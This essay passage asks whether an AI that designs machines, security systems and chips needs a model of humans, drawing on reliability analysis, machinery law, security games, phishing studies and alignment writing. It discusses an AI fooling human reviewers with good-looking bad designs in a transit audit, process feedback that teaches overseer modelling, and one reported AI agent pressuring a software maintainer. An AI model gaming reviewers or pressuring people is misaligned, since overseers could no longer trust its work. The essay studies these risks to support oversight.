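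### Putting a number on human error

Engineers in other industries calculate the probability of human error, a practice called human reliability analysis. This probability is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities to make them. Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann compiled the best-known tables in a 1983 handbook for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They estimate that an operator who ticks off each step on a written list of more than ten steps has a 0.003 probability of leaving out a particular step. Their error factor of 3 gives a plausible range of 0.001 to 0.009.

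This is a behavioural statistic, and an AI could use it as easily as the failure rate of a valve. But a ninefold range for a routine task in a control room suggests how uncertain a figure for a frightened pilot would be. People's errors are also less likely to be independent than valve failures. If a second operator checks the list and the two operators' errors are unrelated, the chance that both miss a step is 0.003 × 0.003, or about 1 in 110,000. But a checker who trusts a colleague may look less carefully. If he misses half of the steps the colleague missed, the chance that both miss a step rises to about 1 in 670.

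Whether a design meets a safety requirement can depend on what the analyst assumes about the crew. The FAA wants catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Suppose that a sensor fails once in 100,000 hours, and that the failure is catastrophic only if the crew respond wrongly. If the probability of a wrong response is 0.003, catastrophic failures would occur about 30 times in a billion hours, and the design would not pass. If the analyst assumes that the crew always respond correctly, the calculated rate is zero and the design passes.

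Aircraft designers could set probability aside, as the FDA does with use errors, and assume that the pilots never respond correctly. This requires no knowledge of pilots, but it often makes a system more expensive because the system must survive failures that a competent crew would have handled.

### Misuse that a manufacturer must foresee

Unlike the people discussed so far, many people don't try to use things properly, and machinery manufacturers have a legal duty to expect this. ISO 12100, the main international standard for machine safety, defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from readily predictable human behaviour. The Machinery Directive, the European Union's current law, has almost the same definition, but refers to use not intended in the instructions. The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2021)202* (2021), part of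 the proposal for a new Machinery Regulation, kept the Directive's wording. Gowling WLG's *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026) notes that the Regulation will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires manufacturers to "envisage" any reasonably foreseeable misuse when they design a machine and write its instructions. They must also design the machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk, and make sure that foreseeable operating errors don't lead to dangerous situations. The regulation covers foreseeable malicious interference with control systems as well.

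The manufacturer must therefore predict human behaviour. The Regulation defines a manufacturer as a person or a legal entity, such as a company, so a company could let an AI design the machine and have its own staff anticipate misuse. It is harder to say whether the staff could do this beforehand, with a checklist, or would have to examine every design.

The definition makes the checklist more workable because it covers only behaviour that is "readily" predictable. ISO 12100 also lists common patterns: people react by reflex when a machine malfunctions, stop concentrating, take the easiest way to do a job, and keep a machine running because they are under pressure. Official accident records can add to such a list. EU law requires the European Commission to consider at least four years of accident data when deciding which kinds of machine need stricter assessment.

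But an entry such as "people take the easiest way" doesn't specify what they will do with a particular machine. Suppose a press has a guard that takes 4 seconds to open and close, and a worker makes 900 parts in a shift. Opening and closing the guard for each part takes an hour of every shift, so somebody will probably tape down the switch that detects whether it is closed. An experienced safety engineer would foresee this immediately.

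A program could also find this misuse by calculating how much time each safety step takes, looking for simple ways around it, and reporting every case where defeating it would save a lot of time. This is a decision model, but it is as crude as the one that predicts a supplier's price rise, since it represents only a worker who wants to finish sooner.

Other misuse depends on what people believe. Somebody may climb on a machine because a flat cover looks like a step, or reach into it because it has gone quiet and seems to be off. Safety engineers can add these cases to a checklist once they have seen them. But an AI that designed new kinds of machines would create opportunities for misuse that nobody had seen, and having checked the list would be a weak defence if any sensible person would have noticed the problem in the drawing. A checklist can probably cover most of the duty for familiar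 machines, but for unfamiliar ones either a person has to look at the design or the AI has to be able to imagine what people will believe about the machine.

### Removing the hazard

The Regulation also requires manufacturers to deal with risks in a set order. They must first eliminate hazards or reduce them as far as possible through inherently safe design. They must then use guards or other protective measures against the remaining risks, and warn users about any risks those measures don't cover.

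This order suits an AI that doesn't understand people, because removing a hazard protects them however they behave. If the opening of the press is too narrow for a finger, it doesn't matter how much time a guard would take or whether a worker would be tempted to tape down a switch. With this inherently safe design, the designer needs only a fixed measurement, the width of a finger, instead of a model of how workers make decisions.

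The same approach works for the bridge and the airliner. Engineers added dampers to the Millennium Bridge, so it stays steady without people having to walk differently. The number of walkers needed to start the bridge swaying is proportional to the damping, so ten times the damping allows ten times the crowd. Boeing's revised MCAS compares the two sensors and does not act if they disagree. It also moves the tail only once for each high reading, and never so far that the pilots can't counter it with the control column. The revised design depends much less on how quickly a crew can make sense of the alarms.

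Safety of this kind often makes a machine less useful. A robot arm moving at half speed hits somebody with a quarter of the energy, but each movement takes twice as long. An AI that didn't know where people were likely to stand might have to slow the arm down everywhere, while a designer who knew that nobody stood behind it could let it move faster there.

Some hazards can't be removed because they come from what the machine is for. A saw has to cut, and a pilot who can steer an aeroplane away from a mountain can also steer it into one. An AI with no model of people could treat users as a source of arbitrary commands and check that no sequence of commands causes harm, but this check would reject every aeroplane. A designer of such machines has to trust users to some extent, and deciding how much requires some knowledge of them, whether the AI or someone else has that knowledge.

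Where relevant, the Regulation also requires machines that learn and act with some autonomy to respond to people appropriately, for instance through speech or gestures, and to tell operators what they are about to do. A factory robot that does this well may need its own human model. An AI without a human model could still design the arm, motors and brakes, but somebody else would have to supply the software that deals with people.

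## Security against human attackers

Unlike a worker who tapes down a safety switch to finish sooner and may cause an injury by accident, an attacker wants to do damage, searches a design for its weakest point, and changes plans when the defender does. Security therefore looks like the strongest reason for a designing AI to understand people.

How much a designer needs to understand about people to defend against human attackers depends on how the designer describes the attacker. A worst-case adversary is a list of capabilities, such as the ability to read every message on a network, and the design has to withstand anything those capabilities allow. Specifying one takes no psychology. A behavioural adversary is an account of what attackers tend to do, such as which airport terminal they would choose, and that account is almost entirely psychology.

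### Attackers without psychology

In 1983 the computer scientists Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described an attacker who controls an entire network. The Dolev–Yao attacker can read, copy, block and redirect every message, and can build new messages from pieces of old ones, but cannot decrypt a message without the key. Engineers use this attacker to test protocols, which are fixed sequences of messages that computers exchange for purposes such as proving their identities to each other. A protocol passes if no series of moves lets the attacker learn a secret or assume a false identity. A program can search through these moves without representing what the attacker wants or believes.

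An automatic search for attacks can find flaws that experts miss. In 1995 the computer scientist Gavin Lowe discovered a flaw in a protocol that Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder had published 17 years earlier. If Alice starts a conversation with a dishonest partner, the partner can re-encrypt her messages for Bob and convince Bob that he is talking to Alice. Lowe then showed that an automatic checker could find the attack, and that adding one name to one message prevents it.

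Dolev and Yao simply assumed that nobody can break the encryption. Cryptographers support this with a guarantee that covers every attacker whose computing power stays within certain bounds. In one standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, receives one of them in encrypted form, and has to guess which it is. Tossing a coin gives the right answer half the time. The encryption is secure if, for every attacker A whose computing time grows no faster than a polynomial in the key length n,

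|Pr(A guesses correctly) − 1/2| ≤ ε(n)

where ε(n) shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in n. "Every attacker" includes a bored student, an intelligence agency, and somebody using a method that nobody has invented yet. The guarantee usually depends on an unproven assumption that some problem is hard to solve, but that is an assumption about mathematics and not about people. A key of 128 bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about 11 trillion years to get through them all.

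The guarantee also assumes that the key is random. If a user picks one of the million most popular passwords, the same machine will find it in a trillionth of a second. Having the computer choose the key is simpler than studying which passwords people like. Attackers may also have capabilities that the designer left off the list. Someone who measures a chip's power consumption while it decrypts a message may learn the key without breaking the encryption algorithm, and an AI that knows electronics could foresee that. Bribery of the system's administrator is harder to rule out by calculation, but a designer can require two administrators to approve every important change.

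### When full protection costs too much

Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of an attacker who tries every key and adds almost no work for the defender. Adding guards is much more expensive than lengthening a key. An airport with eight terminals and three patrols leaves at least five terminals unguarded at any moment, so a worst-case adversary who can attack any terminal at any time will succeed.

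Nuclear regulators deal with this by limiting which attackers a plant must be able to repel. The official description of those attackers is called a design basis threat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used such descriptions since 1979 and revises them when it thinks the threat has changed. The legal text on eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or be killed and know which equipment to hit. They may come in one or more groups, through one or more entry points, and may have inside help. According to World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations*, an updated version of the rule covers attacks by land, water and internet, but not from the air.

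An engineer can use the phrase "willing to kill or be killed" without imagining the state of mind it describes. It means that fear of death will not stop the attack, so walls and guards must. Most of the description of the attackers concerns numbers, training and equipment, and an AI could design a fence against these as it would design a barrier against a flood.

The officials who write the description do need to know about real attackers, just as the committees that chose 2.5 seconds for drivers' reactions needed to know about real drivers. Unlike drivers, though, attackers may change their behavior in response to the standard. An attacker who learns that a plant can repel a certain number of people may bring more, or may come by air. A design basis threat is therefore a decision about how much protection to pay for, and it leaves out some real attackers.

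### Sharing out the guards

A defender with too few guards to cover every target can make the guards' movements unpredictable. Game theorists study this as a Stackelberg security game. The defender first commits to a set of probabilities, such as guarding one gate on 75% of days. The attacker learns these probabilities by watching, then picks a target without knowing where the guards will be that day.

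Suppose that one guard protects two gates. A successful attack costs the defender 5 at gate A and 1 at gate B, and the attacker gains the same amount. An attack on a guarded gate fails, which costs the attacker 1 and the defender nothing. If the guard spends a share x of the time at gate A, the attacker can expect

U(A) = 5(1 − x) − x = 5 − 6x

U(B) = x − (1 − x) = 2x − 1

At x = 0.75, both gates are worth 0.5 to the attacker. The defender would much prefer an attack on gate B, since they would lose 0.75 on average there and 1.25 at gate A. The standard solution, called a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that an indifferent attacker picks the target that is better for the defender. If the attacker instead chooses between the gates with equal probability, the defender loses 1.00 on average. The usual justification for the assumption is that the guard can spend slightly more time at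 gate A to make gate B the attacker's better choice, but this works only if the attacker notices tiny differences.

The defender can also ignore the attacker's wishes and minimize the larger of the two possible losses. This means setting 5(1 − x) equal to x, so the guard spends five-sixths of the time at gate A, and the average loss is 0.83 whichever gate the attacker chooses. The calculation uses no information about the attacker. Here, ignoring the attacker's wishes adds at most 0.08 to the average loss, the difference between 0.83 and 0.75. The increase would be larger if attackers had no interest in gate A, because the guard would then spend most of the time protecting a gate that nobody wanted to attack.

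Los Angeles International Airport used a program based on security games, called ARMOR, to plan its patrols, and a related program called IRIS schedules air marshals on flights. The planners could not be sure that attackers would watch the patrols before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) proves that, in a class of games that includes ARMOR's, the best strategy against an attacker who watches is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't. In those games, planners therefore don't need to know whether attackers watch.

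### Predicting an imperfect attacker

Real people don't always choose the best target. The quantal response rule represents this by making better targets more likely choices without making them certain:

P(i) = exp(λUᵢ)/Σ exp(λUⱼ)

where P(i) is the probability that the attacker chooses target i, Uᵢ is what that target is worth to the attacker, and the sum runs over all the targets. The number λ measures how closely the attacker's choices follow these values. Suppose that two targets are worth 2 and 1. If λ is 0, the attacker chooses each half the time. If λ is 1, the better target has a probability of e²/(e² + e) ≈ 0.73. At λ = 10 the probability exceeds 0.9999, and as λ grows without limit the attacker becomes perfectly rational.

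This is a decision model because it predicts how attackers will respond to untried patrols, although it describes their whole psychology with a single number. If attackers chose between the two gates at random, a defender who predicted this could keep the guard at gate A all the time and lose only 0.5 on average, compared with the 0.83 that the defender could guarantee without knowing anything about the attackers. But if the attackers noticed that the guard never moved, they would always go to gate B, and the loss would rise to 1.

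### Robust methods against behavioural ones

Researchers have tested whether such predictions are worth the risk. *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games* (Pita, John and colleagues, 2012) introduced MATCH, a method that deliberately avoids modelling how people decide. It starts from the attacker's best choice. If the attacker chooses something worse, the defender's extra loss must not exceed β times what the attacker gives up. A β of 0 gives the worst-case solution, and a very large β gives the standard Stackelberg solution. With β = 1, the guard in the two-gate example would spend 79% of the time at gate A, compared with 75% in the Stackelberg solution and 83% in the worst-case solution.

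The researchers recruited 363 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Players chose which of eight gates to attack while three guards protected the gates, and could earn 15 cents for each point they won. On 100 new sets of payoffs, MATCH did significantly better than a method based on quantal response in 42 cases and significantly worse in 6, with no clear difference in the other 52. The quantal response model also described the players poorly, since a statistical test rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 cases.

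The quantal method might have lost because λ was poorly estimated, so the researchers estimated it again for 15 of the games that MATCH had won. MATCH still won 8 of them and lost none. Choosing only games that MATCH had won biased the test in its favour, but the result shows that a better estimate of λ was not enough to make the quantal method outperform MATCH.

A year later, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, reversed the result with a better model of the players. They kept the quantal rule but replaced the target's expected value with a weighted sum,

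U = −9.85x + 0.37R + 0.15P

where x is the probability that a guard covers the target, R is the attacker's reward for success and P is the (negative) penalty for failure. They estimated the weights from 33 people who played ten games. The weights suggest that the players cared a great deal about guards. If two targets have the same payoffs but one has 10 percentage points more coverage, the model predicts that the better-guarded one will attract only about 37% as many attacks as the other. This model fitted the players' choices in 51% of 100 test games, compared with 8% for the original quantal model.

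Nguyen and colleagues then tested the new method against MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins, with the 2012 experiment in the top row for comparison.

| Players and game | Behavioural method won | No clear difference | MATCH won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets, original quantal model (2012) | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Online workers, 8 targets, new model (2013) | 13 | 8 | 1 |
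| Intelligence experts, 8 targets, new model | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts were serving or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They were somewhat more rational than the online workers, with a λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77. Under the quantal rule, if two targets differed by one point, the experts would choose the better one 71% of the time and the workers 68%. Both groups were far from perfectly rational. The new method beat one designed for perfectly rational attackers in 19 of the 22 games, with no clear difference in the other three.

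These experiments support modelling attackers, but only if the model is good. A poor model did worse than MATCH, which has no model of how people make mistakes. The new model had a smaller advantage against the experts, who probably resemble real attackers more than online workers do. Nguyen and colleagues also chose payoffs for which the methods gave different answers, so the methods would probably differ less on an ordinary security problem. An AI designer restricted to MATCH would lose some protection but still do respectably. If human researchers gave it the three weights, it would have a decision model, but that model wouldn't help it much to deceive an inspector.

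The latest work suggests that some of the benefit credited to behavioural models has little to do with behaviour. In *Beyond Best Response*, Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on two computer networks where the defender plants decoys among machines with real software flaws. A strategy based on quantal response beat the standard Stackelberg strategy in all 144 combinations of assumed and actual λ across four games. In one game, the average gain was only 0.19 points on a loss of about 77, and the two strategies put their decoys in almost the same places. In another, the standard strategy did about 17 points worse than calculated.

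Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to ties: the standard strategy makes several machines equally attractive, then assumes the attacker will pick the one that suits the defender, as in the two-gate example. Dropping that assumption requires no knowledge of attackers. In a further test, the quantal strategy also did better against 12 of 18 simulated attackers, including some that made decisions in quite different ways. It did slightly worse against four that usually or always chose the single best target. All of these attackers were programs, so the results don't show how well the strategy would work against people.

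### Poachers

Rangers in a wildlife reserve have the guards' problem on a much larger scale, but unlike airport police, they have a long record of attacks. Poachers set snares repeatedly, and rangers write down where they find them. Researchers have used these records to build PAWS, a system that predicts where poachers will strike and plans patrols.

*AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that an early approach was only partly successful on real data from Queen Elizabeth National Park in Uganda. In the first field test of a later version, rangers went to two rarely patrolled areas and found three sets of snares in a month, which was better than 91% of past months. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (2019) reports that rangers in a Cambodian reserve confiscated over 1,000 snares in one month. We can't tell from these totals how many snares the rangers would have found without the model, but in tests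 in both countries, it also separated high-risk areas from low-risk ones well.

In China, a similar model led rangers to 22 snares in two days, but to only 7 in 34 patrol shifts over the following months. *Exploiting Data and Human Knowledge for Predicting Wildlife Poaching* (2018) quotes the rangers' explanation that the authorities had become less tolerant of poaching that year. If they were right, the poachers had responded to a change missing from the old records. Unlike statistics about steel, statistics about attackers go out of date when the attackers respond to new conditions.

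PAWS shows that behavioural statistics can be enough when attacks are frequent and attackers change slowly. Attacks on nuclear plants are too rare to supply such statistics, so planners there must rely on a worst-case description or someone's judgement.

### The defender's own staff

Attackers often bypass guards and encryption by asking an employee to let them in. In phishing, they send an email that tricks the reader into clicking a link or giving away a password. Researchers in usable security, who study whether ordinary people can operate protective measures correctly, therefore have to account for tired and hurried users, as researchers studying infusion pumps do.

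Many organisations send fake phishing emails to their own staff and show a training page to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on over 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Each employee was randomly assigned to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, which saw only an error page after clicking. Over eight months and ten different emails, training reduced the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. Employees who completed an interactive course were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

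The wording of the email made far more difference than the training. Some emails fooled 1–2% of recipients and others more than 30%. Over 56% of employees clicked on at least one link during the study, so an organisation can't solve the problem by finding a few careless people.

Some employees are still more vulnerable than others. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 fake-email campaigns involving 19,341 employees at an American university between 2016 and 2020. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for everyone else. After statistical adjustments, the researchers estimated that the click and the training page it triggered raised the later risk by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points. They attribute most repeat clicking to lasting differences between employees, although 7.1 points is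 about two-thirds of the raw 10.7-point gap. The study did not assign the training at random, so its evidence is weaker than that of the Californian experiment.

Even effective training would leave a large organisation exposed, because an attacker may need only one click. If an email goes to 100 people and each has a 1 in 10 chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If training halved each person's chance of clicking, the chance that nobody clicks would still be only about 1 in 170.

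A better remedy is to make the mistake harmless. A passkey is a cryptographic credential on a user's phone or computer, and the browser offers it only to the website where the user registered it. A user fooled by a convincing email has no matching passkey to use on the fake site and no password to type in. This works like the dialysis connectors that fit only the right fluid, and an AI could design it from cryptography alone. It doesn't stop an attacker from telephoning the help desk and asking for a new passkey. The designer can prevent that by requiring an in-person identity check for replacements, which takes staff time and annoys people who have lost their phones.

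An AI that tried to protect employees by predicting their mistakes would have to learn which messages fool which employees, the same information a phisher wants. If some of those employees also supervised the AI, it would have acquired an overseer model through ordinary security work. Passkeys and identity checks avoid the need to collect this information. However, technical tasks do not always keep an AI away from people. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that an AI agent in a test had put social pressure on a software maintainer while working on a technical task.

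### The fusion generator

So far the designer has known what to protect, but John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, describes a case where nobody realises there is a security problem. In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario*, he imagines asking a future language model, "GPT-N", for a cheap fusion generator he could build in his garage. It never occurs to him to ask whether the generator could easily be turned into a bomb, though the model would have answered yes. The design works, he shares the plans online, and soon anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

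The user in this story means well, and nobody deceives anyone. Wentworth concludes that a tool is unsafe if its safety depends on users asking the right questions, because the most valuable uses of a powerful AI are in areas where people don't know what to ask. He thinks that the more complex the problems an AI can handle, the more it needs its own model of what humans want. If he is right, an AI that knows only physics would be especially dangerous as a designer of powerful machines.

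An AI designer needs several kinds of knowledge to give a useful warning that a generator could be turned into a bomb. It needs enough physics to know that a modified generator could release its energy all at once. It must know how hard the modification would be, which depends on the tools, materials and skills that people can get, and a table could supply much of that information. It must allow for somebody wanting to make a bomb, which a designer that plans for the worst case already does. It must also recognise that an explosion matters enough to mention.

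A rule could cover this particular danger without any model of the user. The AI might have to report every simple rearrangement of a device's parts and fuel that could release more than 4.2 gigajoules, the energy of a tonne of TNT, in less than a second. GPT-N presumably knew a great deal about people from its training text and still gave no warning, so the scenario lacks a routine check more than a human model. The rule helps much less with dangers that nobody has listed. A new chemical that made it easy to poison a city's water or to forge any signature would pass a test for explosions. To recognise such dangers in general, a designer needs a fairly broad idea of what people value, or somebody else has to examine each design.

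In the comments under the scenario, one reader objected that nothing is inherently safe, not even a knife, and that the usual argument for tool AI is only that it doesn't work against its users. Wentworth answered with a story about an aeroplane whose flap and landing gear levers were identical and next to each other. Pilots kept pulling the wrong one until somebody put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He argued that a designer who removes a danger takes a risk once, whereas leaving the danger to users means taking a risk at every use. If each use had a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending in disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 1,000 uses would be 63%. The reader thought this too pessimistic because accident rates have fallen for centuries as people have learned to handle dangerous technology, and AI could help them keep learning.

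Others saw the scenario as a misuse problem that developers could address by restricting access to the model. One reply was that this would not have helped, because a small group of trusted users could overlook the same question. Another sceptic noted that a bomb-maker needs materials as well as a design. This is a good objection for some garage weapons, but it fails if the generator uses materials that anyone can buy.

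One commenter doubted that a model which imitates human writing would behave as Wentworth imagined. The commenter supposed that any easy fusion design could become a bomb, and that 99% of its inventors would notice this and keep quiet. The other 1% would miss the danger and publish. A model that learned from human writing, if asked to continue an article on how to build a fusion reactor, would then imitate one of these inventors and overlook the danger too.

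"Consent-based helpfulness" is the most demanding proposal for the designer. Before handing over the plans, the AI would have to believe that the user wanted the generator and understood how it would affect the world. To judge that, it would need a model of the user's beliefs, and the user is often the person who approves its work. A designer without human models could instead attach the same list of physical dangers to every design, whoever asked for it. The user would then have to read the list, and could easily miss a warning about bombs if the list was long.

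## Designs that a human overseer can check

A design and its warnings protect people only if somebody reads and understands them. An inspector who receives ten thousand unlabelled coordinates can't tell whether the bridge they describe is safe. People who supervise an AI designer therefore want legible output, meaning a design or argument that a human reviewer can follow and check.

Knowing what readers find easy helps a writer explain things clearly. An engineer who writes a report for colleagues skips the steps they will fill in for themselves and spells out the ones they would get wrong. She could use the same knowledge to hide a mistake in a step she knows they won't check. Rewarding an AI for clear explanations may therefore teach it how its readers think, which a ban on human models was supposed to prevent.

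### The transit audit

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant imagine that developers have built an AI to design a mass transit system for a new city but aren't sure it is safe. The developers run it in a sandbox on data for a made-up city, then on data for stranger made-up cities to see how it performs under unfamiliar conditions. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments, metrics and other evidence that they are good. The developers must then decide whether to run the AI on the real city and build what it proposes.

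Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the designs more if the AI did not model people. Such an AI knows about transit but not about its reviewers, so a design that impresses them probably does so because it is good. An AI that models people can also aim directly for the reviewers' approval. It will fool them to the extent that bad designs that look good are easier to come up with than good ones. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where the more a student studies past papers instead of the subject, the more her mark reflects her skill at passing that exam rather than her knowledge.

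A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 10% of the designs an AI might propose are good, and that reviewers pass 95% of those. The chance that a design they pass is good is

P(good | passed) = (0.1 × 0.95)/(0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × q)

where q is the share of bad designs that they pass. If q is 5%, then out of 1,000 designs the reviewers pass 95 good ones and 45 bad ones, so a passed design is good about 68% of the time. If the AI has learned what looks good and q rises to 50%, they pass the same 95 good designs and 450 bad ones, and the figure falls to about 17%. The reviewers may not notice anything wrong. They used to pass 14% of the designs and now pass about 55%, which looks like progress.

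The calculation assumes that knowing about people doesn't improve the designs. For a transit system it probably would, since people ride it. But with q at 50%, the share of good designs would have to rise from 10% to about 53% before the reviewers could trust a passed design as much as they did before. An improvement that large is conceivable for a transit system but very hard to believe for a heat exchanger.

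A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers make different mistakes, as with operators who check each other's work. If they do, a design that both approve is good about 98% of the time. But an AI that has learned what reviewers in general like will fool both with the same design.

One might reply that an AI with a good model of what people want would know that they don't want to be fooled, and would act on this. Kumar and Garrabrant answer that the developers would then be relying on the AI to have learned this preference correctly and to satisfy it, even though they ran the audit because they weren't sure they could rely on it in such ways.

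The developers need an independent audit, a check by someone whose judgement the designing system was not optimised to satisfy. Even an AI without human models doesn't guarantee one. People who keep rejecting designs and adjusting the system will gradually select for designs that get past them, though Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker.

### Judging results and judging methods

Developers can judge an AI by its results alone (outcome feedback) or also by how it reached them (process feedback). For a transit system, outcome feedback might be the average journey time in a simulation. Process feedback would include an engineer's opinion of the AI's reasons for choosing a station's location.

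This distinction became important in 2021, when Garrabrant and Shah debated two methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. In iterated distillation and amplification, which Christiano proposed, people break a hard problem into pieces with the help of AI assistants, and developers train a new AI to imitate the whole team. In the other method, called debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Shah began by saying that developers could use the first method to build a very capable physics AI that knew little about people. Garrabrant objected that these methods require people to oversee the work as well as do it. Even if the task is only to solve equations, the overseers bring a lot of human judgement into the training.

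Shah then restated the objection in a stronger form. Outcome feedback can contain almost no information about people, because a measurement of drag or conductivity is the same whoever takes it. But unless there is a single correct way to judge reasoning that doesn't depend on human opinion, the AI will learn from process feedback what its overseers think good reasoning looks like.

He guessed that process feedback might multiply the information about people in a physics task by ten, though he said he had made the number up. For sales or marketing, he thought it would add about 1%. Both figures are consistent with process feedback adding about the same amount of information to each kind of task. If a physics task contains 100 bits of information about people and a marketing task contains 90,000, an extra 900 bits would make the physics total ten times as large but increase the marketing total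 by only 1%.

The marketing task is full of information about customers, whereas the 900 bits of process feedback are information about the overseers, which the system could use to model them. Garrabrant agreed that process feedback would hardly change the amount of information in a marketing task, but still thought it brought the system somewhat closer to manipulation.

Shah conceded that he had not appreciated this point before the conversation and that his original claim was too strong. The point made him slightly more interested in AI without human models, because process feedback might introduce unnecessary risks, but he still would not have put resources into the idea. A system that gets only outcome feedback can reach its answers by any method, including a dangerous one. Shah expected that overseers who could examine the reasoning would catch manipulation well enough to justify the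 added risk. By oversight he also meant looking for signs of deception inside the network, testing the AI on cases chosen to make it fail, and asking what it would have done in other circumstances.

Neither of them was very enthusiastic about the two methods without process feedback. Shah said a debate judged only by results would be like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself.

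Garrabrant also suggested a compromise in which the people in the training process would follow a procedure so strict that well-meaning aliens could do their job almost as well. The AI might then learn how to break problems down without learning much about people. Donald Hobson, who had objected to mutual information as a test, pointed out that people solving equations would still reveal things about themselves through side channels. For instance, overseers who always hesitate at the same kind of step reveal what they find difficult. Garrabrant accepted this in theory but hoped that a system could do something very useful before the leaks mattered.

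The compromise suits engineering better than most fields, because engineers already have many impersonal rules for judging a calculation. The units on both sides of an equation must match, energy must balance, and the answer should not change when a simulation uses a finer grid. A program can apply all of these rules to an AI's calculations. They don't cover the choice of what to calculate, so judging that depends on an overseer's opinion.

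### Chips that people can't read

Outcome feedback alone has already produced working designs that nobody understands. *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (Gruet, 2026) describes a method that Vinay Chenna and Hossein Hashemi developed at the University of Southern California for designing chips that send and receive radio signals. The method divides the chip's metal layers into tiny pixels and starts from a familiar shape, such as a spiral. It then adds or removes metal at random, simulates the circuit after each change, and keeps the changes that improve performance, which results in a pattern that looks like a QR code.

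The search uses no neural network and no training data. Chenna calculated that generating enough data would take decades, since one component can have about 10³²⁴ possible layouts. Few design systems could contain less information about people, yet a commercial factory has made the chips it designed, some of which cover the frequencies that 5G phones use. Neither Chenna nor Hashemi, who has designed such chips for nearly 30 years, can explain why the shapes work.

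A group at Princeton had already produced similar shapes with deep learning. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives*, Karahan, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported a method that generates such designs in minutes. The Engineer's *AI confounds humans with improved chip designs* quotes the group's leader, Kaushik Sengupta: "Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better." According to Live Science, the group had the chips made and found that they outperformed existing designs.

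Reviewers can therefore approve these chips by measuring what they do, without reading the designs. This is an independent audit in Kumar and Garrabrant's sense, because the search never optimized for a reviewer's approval. However, it did optimize for results in a simulator. A layout that exploits an error in the simulator will pass every simulated test, much as a flattering transit plan would pass a human review, so reviewers need to test the finished chip.

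Measurement is a good substitute for understanding when the product is small and cheap to test. A laboratory can run a chip at every frequency it is meant to handle, but nobody can build a transit system twice to compare versions. Tests also reveal only what somebody thought to measure, and they are little help when something goes wrong. Sengupta told The Engineer that human designers still have to correct some of the AI's mistakes, which is difficult if they don't know what any part of the layout is for.

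A separate translator may solve part of this problem. In *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?*, Zhou and Sengupta (2026) gave 22 layouts to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Some came from an automatic search, some were random, and some were drawn by hand. Without a calculator or simulator, the model had to describe each layout as an equivalent circuit, a diagram of familiar components that should behave the same way.

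It traced the connections correctly every time, except that it overlooked one isolated tile. It was less reliable with numbers. Its average error in predicting how the optimised layouts would respond was 0.30, compared with 0.76 for always guessing the same standard value. It identified the intended frequency to within 15% for only three of the eight optimised layouts.

Zhou and Sengupta also gave the model seven layouts that had failed their specifications. It could change up to twelve tiles in each and see five simulations of its attempts. All seven layouts improved, and five met their specifications. In one layout, the model identified a large piece of metal that was connected only to ground and joined it to the signal path by changing two tiles. It predicted that the loss would fall from 0.80 to 0.42 decibels, and the simulated loss was 0.46. Zhou and Sengupta did not compare the model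 with a simple random search within the same limits, so the accurate prediction is better evidence of understanding than the number of repairs.

The explanations are useful for oversight because a reviewer can test them instead of relying on how convincing they sound. Zhou and Sengupta simulated the circuits that the language model described and compared the results with simulations of the actual layouts. A persuasive but false explanation would fail that comparison, at least at the frequencies tested. The arrangement also separates the language model, which has extensive knowledge of people, from the search that draws the layouts, which has none. That separation ends when the language model starts moving tiles, because an AI with a model of people is then doing the designing.

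A company could also confine the search to parts that engineers recognise. *K-TRAIL* (2026) cites work by Sengupta and others on AI-designed chips with a "controllable architectural style from classical to non-intuitive". The company could choose a classical style to get a circuit its engineers can follow, but it would give up some of the unfamiliar designs that made the search worthwhile.

### Proofs that a machine can check

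A reviewer can also have a program do the reading. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel checks that each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel has no model of a human, so a confident tone or a tidy layout doesn't affect the check. Barring bugs in the kernel, almost no bad proofs pass, however much the AI knows about people.

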